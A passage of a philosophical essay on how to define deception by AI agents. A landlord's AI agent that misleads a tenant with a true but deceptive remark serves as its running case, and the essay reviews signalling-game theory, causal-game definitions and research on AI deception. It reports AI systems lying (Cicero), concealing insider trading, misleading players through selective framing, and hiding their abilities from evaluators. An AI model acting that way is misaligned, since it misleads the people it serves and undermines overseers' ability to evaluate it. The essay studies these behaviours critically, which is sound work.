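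The choice between these theories affects who counts as having been tricked. Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu, which evolved to enjoy seeing red. They therefore climb a hill each dawn to look at the sunrise or red flowers, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley. Suppose somebody plants a red flag among the snorf and the kimu come running. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means that there are no snorf nearby, so it is false. On Neander's, it means that something is red, so it is true, because the flag is red.

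The flag resembles the agent's reply about the engineer in that both are genuine and both lead someone into trouble. But Neander's theory covers only perception, so it need not imply that the tenant's state is also true. It shows that a rule about functions could excuse the agent if the rule depended only on what triggers a state and not on how the person uses it.

### How much information a signal carries

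Much of the work on deception without beliefs uses sender-receiver games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act that gives each player a payoff. Lewis assumed that both players choose rationally. Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, most fully in *Signals* (2010), so the games can model even bacteria.

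For Skyrms, a signal carries information about a state if it changes the probability of that state. He measures the change in bits:

information about a state = log₂ [P(state given signal) ÷ P(state)]

Suppose someone has inspected the boiler in half of a city's flats. Among the flats whose agents say "An engineer came last week" when asked, nine in ten have had their boiler inspected.

| State of the flat | Probability before the reply | Probability after it | Information |
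|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspected | 0.5 | 0.9 | log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.85 bits |
| Boiler not inspected | 0.5 | 0.1 | log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −2.32 bits |

The number is positive when the signal raises the state's probability and negative when it lowers it. These probabilities are frequencies across the city rather than the tenant's credence, so one can calculate them without knowing anything about her mind.

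Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. The agent's reply is misinformation because it lowers the probability of the true state, which is that nobody has inspected the boiler in the tenant's flat. Skyrms counts misinformation as deception if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. The reply fits this definition if the agent regularly uses it to get leases signed.

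But the information in the reply depends on how often other agents use it to mislead. If they gave it as often for flats without an inspection as for flats with one, hearing it would leave both probabilities at 0.5, and the reply would carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits. By this measure it would no longer misinform anyone, even a tenant new to the city who signed because of it.

### When a firefly's signal is deceptive

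Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to attract mates, and eat the *Photinus* males that approach. Biologists call this deception without supposing that either insect has beliefs.

Skyrms agrees, but his definition gives a less obvious result once the mimicry has become common. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that no female of either kind is near a male, a 0.1 chance that a mate is near and a 0.1 chance that a predator is. If both kinds of female flash equally often, a flash changes these chances to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Skyrms counts a predator's flash as misinformation because it makes a false state (a mate is near) five times as probable, even though it also makes the true state (a predator is near) five times as probable.

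Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third and find nothing, so your probabilities go from one third each to a half, a half and zero. One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and your probability that the ball is there has gone up. On Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, although you have plainly learned something. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis argue that a signal like this doesn't mislead, because a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall.

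By that standard, *Photuris* females deceived males when the mimicry was new and rare, because a flash then meant that a mate was much more likely to be near than a predator. Now that the mimicry is established, a flash indicates only that one or the other is near, and Fallis and Lewis concluded that the mimicry is now sneaky but not deceptive. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares this conclusion with an executive's suggestion that a lie may not be a lie if everyone knows that people are lying.

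Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, avoid the conclusion by giving signals a second kind of content. A signal's informational content is how probable it makes each state. Its functional content is the state that helps explain why senders and receivers keep using the signal as they do. To find it, Shea and his colleagues look for states in which the receiver's response leaves both sender and receiver better off than they would be without signals.

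In their example, male animals advertise their quality to females. A female gets a payoff of 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one and 1 for refusing. Any male gets 2 for mating and 1 otherwise. High-quality males always send a costly signal. Low-quality males sometimes send it too, which lowers their payoff by ½, and females accept half of the males who send it. A low-quality male who sends it can expect ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 − ½ = 1, the same as he would get by not sending it, so he has no reason to change. Half of the males who send the signal are low-quality, so it doesn't rule out either quality. But both sides gain from it only when the male is high-quality, so its functional content is "high quality", and a low-quality male who sends it sends something false.

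Shea and colleagues count this as deception if the female accepts and as attempted deception if she refuses. The same reasoning suggests that the firefly's flash means "here is a mate". Males keep answering flashes only because they sometimes find a mate, so the flashes of predators that eat them are false, however common those predators become.

In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch (2014) also leaves room for false signals. He proposes that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest stable arrangement in which different states have different signals. Fallis and Lewis later changed their position. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a new account of content to explain how mimics do mislead.

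A ban on deception should follow these later accounts. On the purely informational account, the more agents mislead tenants, the less each agent counts as misleading them. On the functional account, the reply remains deceptive as long as tenants respond to it because it sometimes comes with a real inspection. If they stop responding to it altogether, it loses its functional content, but it also no longer misleads them.

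The functional account also separates deception from withholding information. In one of Skyrms's examples, the sender uses the same signal for two states, and the receiver chooses a compromise with a payoff of 8 in either state, instead of the 10 he could get if he knew which state he was in. Skyrms calls this deception. Shea and colleagues disagree because the signal conveys only that one of the two states holds, which is true. An agent that refused to discuss the boiler would likewise leave the tenant uninformed without deceiving her.

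### A rule about functions

Shea and colleagues locate the falsehood in the signal, which doesn't quite fit the boiler case because the agent's sentence was true. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, locate it in the receiver. They define a deceptive trait as one whose function is to cause a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else. A stick insect's shape copies a twig, and "An engineer came last week" copies what an honest agent would say about a flat whose boiler an engineer had inspected. Artiga and Paternotte point out that a speaker can even deceive a distrustful listener by telling the truth.

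Their definition suggests a successor rule: *do not put a person's systems into a state whose function requires a condition that does not hold*. The agent could apply it to the tenant like this:

1. The reply would put her into a state that makes her stop asking about an inspection and act as though one had taken place.
2. States of this kind have been useful to her, and to the people she learned from, because they usually occurred when someone really had done the check.
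3. So this state can do its job in the usual way only if someone has inspected this boiler.
4. The agent's records show that nobody has.
5. So the rule forbids the reply.

It doesn't matter that the sentence was true or that the tenant has a good general map of the difference between inspections and meter readings. The rule allows the agent to cut the rent, because the tenant then registers a lower price and the price really is lower. It also allows the agent to recommend a crime novel, since imagining a murder doesn't require a real one. But it would forbid drugging the tenant into the same state, and Mahon doesn't count drugging someone in this way as deceiving them.

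As worded, the rule also covers honest mistakes, because it doesn't mention intention. One repair, based on Artiga and Paternotte's definition, is to forbid only replies whose function is to cause a false state. They think a human utterance can get its function from the speaker's intentions. An agent's reply might get its function from the process that selected it, such as training that reinforced replies of that kind because of their effects.

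If the agent's replies get signatures by putting tenants into false states, causing those states is part of the replies' function. An example from Neander helps answer the objection that their function is only to get signatures. Natural selection favoured a new form of haemoglobin in some antelopes because it took up more oxygen, which let them reach higher ground, where they found better pasture and had more young. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for every one of these effects. The tenants' false states are likewise a step towards the signatures. On this account, we don't have to decide whether the agent wanted the tenant to believe in the inspection or only wanted her to sign.

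The rule is still too broad. A vaccine triggers an immune response whose function is to fight an infection, though the patient has none. A film makes the visual system register movement in a series of still pictures. Nobody would want the rule to forbid vaccines and films, so the drafter should limit it to states that people rely on when they decide what to do. But a state that represents the world, can be false and guides decisions is very close to what realists mean by a belief. An eliminativist who accepts this rule can insist that such states needn't resemble sentences, but there is little else in the realist view that she can deny.

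### Whether the state is about flies, food or small dark things

The disagreement over what the frog's state represents could be a problem for the rule, because one can describe the tenant's state in similar ways.

| What the frog's state might mean | What the tenant's state might mean | Whether it is true of the flat | The rule's verdict on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something small, dark and moving is there | An agent has mentioned an engineer | Yes | Allowed |
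| Food is there | The boiler is safe | Perhaps | Forbidden only if the boiler is unsafe |
| A fly is there | Someone inspected the boiler | No | Forbidden |

If nothing settles which description is right, the agent can pick the first and mislead tenants freely.

Neander's theory gives a reason to reject the first description. She allows that selection favours responding to light from an object, but only as a means of responding to the object itself, so the state represents the object. Similarly, people learn to respond to remarks about engineers in order to keep track of what engineers have done. Her theory is about perception, but the point seems to apply equally well to what people learn from each other.

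The second description is harder to exclude. If the job of the tenant's state is to get her a warm flat, it can do that whenever the boiler works, whether or not anyone has inspected it. But she can distinguish an inspected boiler from a safe one, whereas a frog has no comparable way to distinguish flies from food. If her brother, a boiler fitter, told her that this boiler was sound but that nobody had inspected it, she would stop expecting to see a certificate but would still expect to be warm. David Papineau, who explains what beliefs represent by how they help people satisfy their desires, similarly proposes to separate beliefs by comparing the different sets in which they guide action.

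This is also a reason to doubt that uncertainty about what a frog's state represents extends to people. Karl Bergman accepts that the frog's state is somewhat indeterminate in what it represents, but thinks human propositional attitudes probably don't have the same problem. If a person's state can still be read in more than one way, the drafter can forbid any reply that would cause a state that is false on at least one reading, as she could with Dennett's tied interpretations.

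### A tenant with no history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact copy of him. This copy, Swampman, talks just as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the historical account his parts have no functions and his brain states represent nothing. If he asked the landlord's agent about the boiler, the agent could tell him anything without breaking the rule, even if a false answer led him to sign the lease and live in a cold flat, just as it would an ordinary tenant.

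Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no beliefs and think that people who disagree are mistaken. They compare belief to water. Nothing could be water without being H₂O, even though in 1700 it was natural to think that something could. Papineau replies more mildly that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. This seems enough for a rule that protects actual tenants.

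Others give up the idea that functions depend on the distant past. Bence Nanay thinks a trait's function depends on what would contribute to the organism's fitness, and Swampman's states could contribute to his fitness from the start. On Shea's theory, Swampman's states would begin to acquire functions once they had helped him survive or he had learned from their results.

Still, the example counts against treating history as the reason for the rule. Misleading Swampman looks as bad as misleading the tenant because he too would act on a mistake about the boiler. The history of a person's states may help an agent work out what those states represent without being what makes it wrong to mislead her.

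### New beliefs about leases and boilers

Natural selection can't have directly given the tenant's state its function, because nobody's ancestors survived by having true beliefs about boiler inspections. This is a more practical worry than Swampman, because most of what agents tell people concerns things that are recent in evolutionary terms, such as leases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the difficulty of explaining sophisticated concepts the weightiest objection to teleosemantics, and adds that no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how people think about quarks or even carburettors.

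Teleosemanticists reply that functions can also come from learning. The tenant may have learned what an inspection is by seeing certificates, hearing people talk about inspections and having others correct her mistakes. This process kept the states that matched real inspections and discarded others, much as natural selection kept hearts that pumped.

But the tenant's belief about this boiler is only a few seconds old and has had no time to prove useful. On Millikan's account, new things can derive their functions from whatever produced them. An octopus's skin can display a pattern that no octopus has displayed before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus against this stretch of seabed, because the mechanism that made it has the function of producing camouflage. Likewise, the tenant has mechanisms for forming beliefs that match the facts, and they have just produced her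 belief about this boiler.

Papineau's theory suggests how this could work for beliefs about things that nobody has encountered. Once a person's basic beliefs and desires have content, the concepts that make them up have content too, and she can recombine these concepts into new thoughts. The tenant has often thought about boilers and inspections, so she can think about the inspection of a boiler she has never seen, or one that doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply needs much more detail before it is fully convincing. The reply also assumes that thoughts have reusable parts, as Fodor argued.

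If functions come partly from learning, the agent needs the tenant's history as well as her neural state, as it did to work out her credence. A landlord's agent rarely knows how a tenant learned what an inspection is. But it knows that she speaks the language, that she asked whether anyone had inspected the boiler, and how people usually understand the answer it gave, and in her case that should be enough.

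## The behavioural view that belief is a matter of what a person would do

Teleosemantics makes what a person believes depend partly on her history. Many researchers who study deception by AI systems use a behavioural definition of belief, which doesn't depend on her history or on a theory of her brain. Under this definition, a person believes a proposition if she acts as though she had observed it to be true and would act differently if she had observed it to be false. The tenant signs, as she would have after seeing an inspection certificate, and she would have refused if she had learned that nobody had inspected the boiler, so she believes that someone inspected it. Swampman can also have beliefs in this sense as soon as he has a choice to make, because the definition doesn't require a history.

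Dennett also ties belief to behaviour. But he looks for the best interpretation of everything a person does, while this test covers one proposition and one choice at a time.

### Why AI researchers define belief by behaviour

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, give three reasons for using such a definition. It makes no claim about inner states, so nobody first has to settle whether a language model has a mind. Anyone can test whether a system fits it by changing the system's input and watching whether its behaviour changes. And the definition of deception that goes with it doesn't require a lie, so it covers true but misleading statements like the reply about the engineer.

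Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, carried out an intervention of this sort on two language models. Each played a trader who had acted on a secret tip about a merger and was then asked whether it had received any non-public information. In one version of the prompt, the trader's manager, Amy, knew only what the trader reported about the trade. In the other, she had already received the message containing the tip. Nothing else was at stake in the answer. The preference for concealing the tip was higher when Amy didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points in one model and 13 in the other.

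The effect was 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively framed ones. Amy exists only in the prompt, so the experiment tests the speaker and not anyone who might be deceived. Still, it shows how an intervention can change what information has reached a listener without first settling what a belief is.

### Belief, intention and deception in a causal game

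Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate definitions that Ward and others had worked out for structural causal games. A structural causal game is a diagram of chance variables and the players' decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. An arrow into a decision shows what the player observes before choosing. A policy is a player's rule for choosing, given what she observes.

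- **Belief:** a player believes a proposition if she acts as though she had observed that it is true, and would have acted differently had she observed that it is false.
- **Intention:** a player intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is her reason for choosing her policy over an alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, she would be willing to switch.
- **Deception:** *S* deceives *T* about a proposition if *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* has a false belief about the proposition, and *S* doesn't believe it.

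Mahon's definition requires the agent to intend that the tenant have a false belief, which is hard to establish if the agent's model has no entry for belief. On the behavioural view, the agent only has to intend her to sign. If she were certain to sign whatever it told her, the agent would have no reason to prefer the remark about the engineer to the plain truth. So it made the remark to get her to sign, and that intention is enough for the first condition.

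An earlier definition of intention, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, was based on the best outcome a policy could lead to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes an algorithm that influences whether a user watches something. The algorithm does best if the user falls asleep, but it can't influence that. The earlier definition implied that the algorithm intends the user to watch only on the occasions when he falls asleep. The newer definition picks out the outcomes that give the algorithm a reason for its policy. The landlord's agent might likewise do best if the tenant signed and then never used the heating, but it can intend the signature without controlling the heating.

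### The war game

The main example in Sahbane and colleagues' paper is a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller observes its type. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gains 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and otherwise gains nothing. The signaller gains 2 if the target doesn't attack, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

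The table gives the signaller's payoffs. In the first two rows, the target attacks whenever the signaller retreats.

| Signaller's policy | If strong | If weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.8 |
| Always defend | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest, if the target could never attack | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending earns a signaller 0.1 more than honesty does. If every signaller defends, the target earns 0.9 on average by leaving them alone and 0.1 by attacking. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

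Now suppose the signaller is weak but defends, and the target leaves it alone. The target would have done the same if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The last row of the table shows that if the target could never attack, honesty would earn the signaller 3.0 and always defending would earn it 2.9. So when the signaller is weak, it defends only with the intention of preventing an attack. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, so it has deceived the target.

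### A target whose confidence never changes

Before the signaller acts, the target gives a probability of 0.9 to "strong". Every signaller defends, so seeing one defend leaves that probability unchanged. On Skyrms's measure, the signal carries log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.9) = 0 bits. The target's confidence is also exactly right, because nine in ten of the signallers that defend are strong. Under the definition, the target is nevertheless deceived whenever the signaller is weak. The agent's reply, by contrast, raised the tenant's credence from 0.4 to 0.9.

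This verdict is defensible because an honest signaller would have retreated when weak, and the target would then have learned the truth. Mahon and others count keeping someone in a false belief as deceiving them, and the signaller does something similar.

But the three conditions cover more than that, because they don't require *S* to have had any effect on the false belief. The tenant might arrive wrongly convinced that someone has inspected the boiler, and the agent might never mention it but cut the rent to get her signature. All three conditions hold if she would have refused even the lower rent had she known the boiler hadn't been inspected. Perhaps the agent should have told her, but cutting the rent didn't mislead her. A drafter who adopts this definition should add a fourth condition, that the person would not have had the false belief if *S* had acted honestly.

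The verdict also depends on what the target stands to gain. If attacking a weak signaller were worth 10 instead of 1, the target would attack signallers that defend, because 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is more than 0.9. It would then be acting as though it had observed weakness, so it would count as believing the signaller is weak while still thinking the signaller is probably strong. Starace and colleagues call this attitude "acceptance", which seems a better word than "belief". Someone who treats every gun as loaded accepts, in this sense, that the gun in his hand is loaded, though he may be almost sure it isn't.

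### A signaller with no beliefs about itself

The second odd result is that the signaller counts as believing neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it observes its own type, because it defends either way. Sahbane and colleagues end the example by noting that the signaller doesn't believe it is weak. But the third condition for deception concerns whether it believes it is strong, and on their definition it doesn't believe that either.

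Starace and colleagues describe a belief of this kind as "unidentifiable" from behaviour, which seems more accurate than denying that it exists. The difference can matter for an honest speaker. For example, a receptionist might have to read "Someone inspected the boiler" from a card to every caller, whether or not she believes it. She sincerely believes it, but the card is wrong. If we deny that her belief exists because she would behave the same without it, she counts as deceiving the callers when she reads the card to get leases signed, even though she has only made an honest mistake.

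Starace and colleagues also adapt the third condition to algorithms, and their version leads to a different conclusion about the war game. It requires that the algorithm not operate as though the proposition is true, and that it would behave differently if the proposition were true. A weak signaller would behave in exactly the same way if it were strong, so on this version it hasn't deceived anybody.

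### Training an agent not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues used the definitions to compare two ways of training an agent not to deceive. The first, path-specific objectives, removes the signaller's influence on the target's decision during training. In the war game, the signaller is then rewarded only for doing what its type prefers, so it learns the honest policy.

The second method, shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks whether the new policy would deceive the target in any possible setting of the game, and adopts it only if it wouldn't. This is close to a strict constraint on action.

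They also tried both methods on a second game, in which the target bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The signaller sees the number and reports a number to the target. The signaller usually gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up (or on 0, if the number is 2). The target still does best by following every report.

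| Training method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceives | Deceives |
| Path-specific objectives | Learns the best honest policy | Doesn't deceive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Learns the best honest policy | Learns the best honest policy |

Path-specific objectives failed in the number game because the signaller can gain only by influencing the target. A landlord's agent trained this way would have no incentive to mislead tenants or to tell them anything useful.

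Sahbane and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Each game has a single step, the target's policy is fixed, and the program can check every setting only because there are so few. Someone also has to give the program the proposition it checks. In the war game the proposition is obvious, but an agent could mislead a tenant about the boiler, the neighbours, the deposit and much else.

### Definitions that still mention false beliefs

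Other definitions avoid attributing beliefs to the AI system but still attribute them to the human. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One of its examples is Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game *Diplomacy*. When another player asked where it had been during a ten-minute outage, Cicero replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. To apply the definition, we need to know whether Cicero regularly behaved in ways that gave people false beliefs, and whether it did so because it was optimising for something other than truth. We needn't decide whether Cicero itself had beliefs or goals.

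In an appendix, they argue that AI systems may well have beliefs. They cite the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. They also discuss Fodor's stricter view that beliefs require inner representations. But they assume that humans have beliefs and write that the false beliefs AI systems cause are "easily observed", both of which an eliminativist would dispute.

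Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, base their definition on the theory of animal signals. They count a signal as deceptive when the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and the receiver's belief differs from the sender's.

Their discussion describes deception as inducing "false beliefs", but the third condition doesn't require the receiver's belief to be false. Suppose the agent's records are wrong and someone really did inspect the boiler. The remark about the engineer would then give the tenant a true belief that differs from the agent's records. This is deception under the formal definition, but Mahon would call it a failed attempt. The formal definition also mentions the sender's belief, although Chen and colleagues want to avoid assumptions about the system's mental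 states.

Neither definition would protect the ban from the eliminativist's argument, because an AI system can't induce false beliefs in people who have no beliefs. Combining either definition with the behavioural definition of belief, applied to the human, would give "false belief" a meaning again, but it would also bring back the difficulties that the war game illustrates.

Shkolnikov objects instead that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system misled someone. A program might toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and not admit it. This looks like deception, but the effect on the listener had no bearing on whether the program hid the trade. The causal-game definition handles this case well. The coins would land the same way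 whatever the listener was going to do, so the program doesn't intentionally cause the listener's decision.

Asking is a more direct way to find out what a listener believes. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations, such as one between a house seller and a possible buyer. After each of the seller's remarks, they asked a language model what the buyer now believed about the house, and measured how far this was from the truth. Their score, belief misalignment, matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures they tried. It could detect a false belief that never affects a choice. But the score relies on a model that learned from people how to talk about beliefs, so it can't show that everyday talk of belief is sound.

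### How researchers now apply the behavioural definition

Starace and colleagues use the behavioural definition to decide which research on deceptive AI needs special safeguards. Their scheme copies the biosafety levels of biological laboratories. An evaluator first asks whether the system intentionally causes a target to accept a false proposition while not itself operating as though the proposition were true. If not, the research falls outside the scheme. If so, the evaluator scores it from 1 to 4 on five kinds of risk, such as how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. The highest score sets the level. A program that bluffs at Liar's Poker gets level 1, while a system that phrases legislation to hide whose interests it serves gets level 4.

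They also use the definition to separate deception from persuasion, since a persuader operates as though what it promotes is true and a deceiver doesn't. They think the hard cases disappear for algorithms because developers define what an algorithm operates on. That may be right for a program that someone wrote line by line, but it is doubtful for a trained network, whose developers don't choose each thing it treats as true.

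Two of them had also built a deceptive character for a text-based role-playing game. It worked out what a player wanted and then gave advice that suited a different goal. In 95.8% of cases it misled players with true statements and selective framing instead of fabrications, much as the landlord's agent did. The component that profiled players identified their motivations with 98–100% accuracy but their belief systems with only 49%. The players were themselves language models, so the result may not carry over to people, but it suggests that watching what someone does may reveal much less about what she accepts than testing how she would respond to new information.

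### Testing the tenant without a variable for belief

The behavioural definition still works well after an ontology shift because it refers only to observations and acts. The landlord's agent already represents both, so it can test a reply by rerunning the forecast with an extra observation. The table shows her most likely choice in each case.

| What the agent does | Her choice | Had she also seen a certificate | Had she also seen that nobody inspected the boiler |
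|---|---|---|---|
| Says "An engineer came last week" | Signs | Signs | Refuses |
| Cuts the rent | Signs | Signs | Signs |
| Says nothing about the boiler | Refuses | Signs | Refuses |

The last column distinguishes the reply from the rent cut, which a single forecast couldn't do. After the reply, she signs, but she would have refused if she had also seen that nobody inspected the boiler, so she counts as believing that someone did. After the rent cut, she would sign anyway, so her choice doesn't show that she has any belief about the inspection. The agent doesn't have to find a brain state that qualifies as a belief, and an eliminativist can use the word "belief" as shorthand for the pattern in the table.

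The test does less well in the bottom row. The tenant refuses, as she would have if she had seen that nobody inspected the boiler, so by the test she believes that nobody did. But she is unsure, with a credence of 0.4.

### Which acts and which alternatives count

Some beliefs never affect what a person does. Suppose a nurse falsely tells a dying man, who can no longer speak or move, that his son has forgiven him. Most people would say that the man can still be deceived, but a test based only on what he does would show no belief.

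One could ask instead what he would do if he recovered, or what he would say if he could speak. The test would then count most of his beliefs again, including trivial ones, but it would be much less simple. It would require predicting how he would act in a situation that may never arise, and people don't always say what they think. The test's designer would also have to decide which hypothetical acts count.

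In one passage, Starace and colleagues describe belief as acting differently when a proposition is true than when it is false, without mentioning observation. The tenant would fail that test because she hears the same sentence, and so signs, whether or not someone inspected the boiler. The test has to depend on what she would do if she *observed* that nobody had inspected it.

Even then, the result can depend on how she observes that the inspection is missing. If she sees a letter in which the landlord admits hiding this, she may refuse to sign because she no longer trusts him. She might then refuse even after a rent cut, and the test would wrongly count her as having believed there was an inspection. The drafter should choose an observation that tells her as little as possible about anything else.

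Intention likewise depends on which alternative policy we use for comparison. The signaller intends to prevent an attack when we compare its policy with honesty, but not when we compare it with always retreating. If the target could never attack, always retreating would earn the signaller 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is less than the 2.9 from always defending, so it wouldn't switch. An agent that could choose its own comparison could clear itself of deceiving anyone, so the drafter should require a comparison with an honest policy.

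Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that standard games of this kind assume all players share correct beliefs about the world and about one another. But a real tenant may think the agent is a neutral source of information when it is in fact trying to get leases signed.

Foxabbott and colleagues' solution is to give each player her own version of the game, including her view of how the others see it. In their example, a human tests whether an AI system is honest about its abilities, but the system thinks the human is checking for dangerous abilities, so it hides abilities the human can already see. They write each player's beliefs into the model as probabilities instead of deriving them from what she does. The behavioural test can show that the tenant accepted that someone had inspected the boiler, but explaining why a remark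 about an engineer was enough to convince her seems to require ordinary beliefs like these, not derived from behaviour.

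## When a word keeps its referent after its theory is replaced

After the agent replies, something changes in the tenant's brain and she signs. Eliminativists and realists can agree on that but disagree about whether she has a false belief, because they disagree about how well a state must fit folk psychology for the word "belief" to refer to it. If scientists replaced folk psychology with a better theory, the ban on deception would still forbid something only if "belief" still referred to something.

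### Light and demons

When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they gave up much of what people had thought about light, but nobody concluded that light didn't exist. In 1974, the philosopher Steven Savitt introduced terms for two kinds of theory change. A change is ontologically conservative if the new theory keeps the old one's objects, as with light, and ontologically radical if it drops them, as when people concluded that there were no demons. Eliminativists expect the change in our theory of belief to be radical.

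Early eliminativists often mixed up the two kinds of change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Richard Rorty seemed to claim in 1965 both that sensations don't exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas objected that he couldn't consistently claim both. Quine had already doubted that there was any real difference between replacing pains with brain states and discovering that pains are brain states.

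Whether a word like "pain" keeps its referent matters for a rule, because nobody can break a law against causing pain if there are no pains. It may not matter to a neuroscientist, who ends up studying the same brain states either way.

Many changes of theory fall between these extremes. Folk psychology might be right that people act on how they take the world to be, but wrong that they store each belief separately. To say what would then happen to the ban, we need an account of how words refer.

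### How well a state has to fit

On the simplest description theory of reference, a theoretical word refers to whatever fits all or almost all of what the theory claims about it. If folk psychology is wrong about enough, "belief" refers to nothing and a ban on deception forbids nothing. Stich writes in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that eliminativists often write as though they accept this theory. He objects that if a few mistakes were enough to leave a word without a referent, eliminativism would be trivially true, because nobody ever thought common sense was right about everything. By the same standard, the things current scientific theories mention wouldn't exist either, since those theories probably contain a few mistakes too.

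David Lewis's theory is more forgiving. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagines a detective who explains a murder with a story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z. The names are new, so they get their meaning from the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

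Suppose the detective makes one mistake and says Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. Strictly speaking, the story is then true of nobody. Lewis thinks the names still refer to Plum, Peacock and Mustard, because those three come closest to fitting the story, and close enough. If no three people came close, the names would refer to nobody.

Lewis treats folk psychology as a story of the same kind. One writes down the platitudes that everybody knows about what causes mental states and what they cause, and then replaces each mental word with a variable:

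T[*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ]

Here *x*₁ might replace "belief" and *x*₂ "desire". "Belief" then refers to the first item in whichever set of states best fits the whole formula, provided the set fits well enough and no other set fits equally well. Only words we already understand remain in the formula, so the definition isn't circular.

On this theory, the tenant probably has a belief even if her brain doesn't store it separately, since the reply still put her in some state that led her to sign. But Lewis gives no measure of how close the fit must be. He calls the idea of nearly fitting a story "hard to analyze, but easy to understand".

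It is also unclear which platitudes belong in the formula. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, thinks nothing settles this, but that the indeterminacy is usually harmless. For example, one could define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, or add that they combine in simple whole-number ratios, and both definitions would pick out the same things.

"Belief" may be an exception. If no brain state has the internal causal structure that many people attribute to beliefs, whether beliefs exist depends on whether that structure is part of the definition of "belief". Papineau thinks this question currently has no determinate answer, and that we should tighten the definition in such cases. The drafter of a ban on deception could do so by adding that a state can count as a belief even if the brain doesn't store it separately.

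### Words that point at something poorly understood

Causal-historical theories of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made influential, don't require speakers to be right about what they refer to. Someone first applies a word to a thing or a sample, and later speakers inherit its referent by learning the word from earlier speakers. People could therefore refer to water while being wrong about what it was.

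Lycan used this idea to defend the existence of beliefs. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, quote him as "entirely willing to give up fairly large chunks" of common sense about belief. He expected the word "belief" to still refer to the same thing, some information-bearing inner state, perhaps one with few of the properties people usually attribute to beliefs.

On Lycan's view, the ban would survive almost any discovery about the brain, since the tenant surely has some inner state that carries information about the boiler. But this view makes it hard to see how anyone could ever show that a word refers to nothing. Stich complains that even phlogiston might exist on this view, because it would be oxygen, and the early chemists would just have been wrong about it in many ways. Papineau adds that "spirit possession" would refer to psychological disturbance.

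Recent work looks for a position between description and causal theories of reference. Hao combines the two in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, because description theories struggle to explain how words keep their referents when theories change, and critics say causal theories make reference too easy. In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat proposes selecting terms whose referents we can specify within the range where a theory's predictions are accurate.

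Rivat's examples come from physics, but the proposal also suits folk psychology, which predicts well what a tenant will do after hearing an answer but explains mental illness badly. If everyday cases are enough to specify what a belief is, the word "belief" could keep its referent despite folk psychology's failures elsewhere, and everyday cases are mostly what the ban concerns.

### A word with two successors

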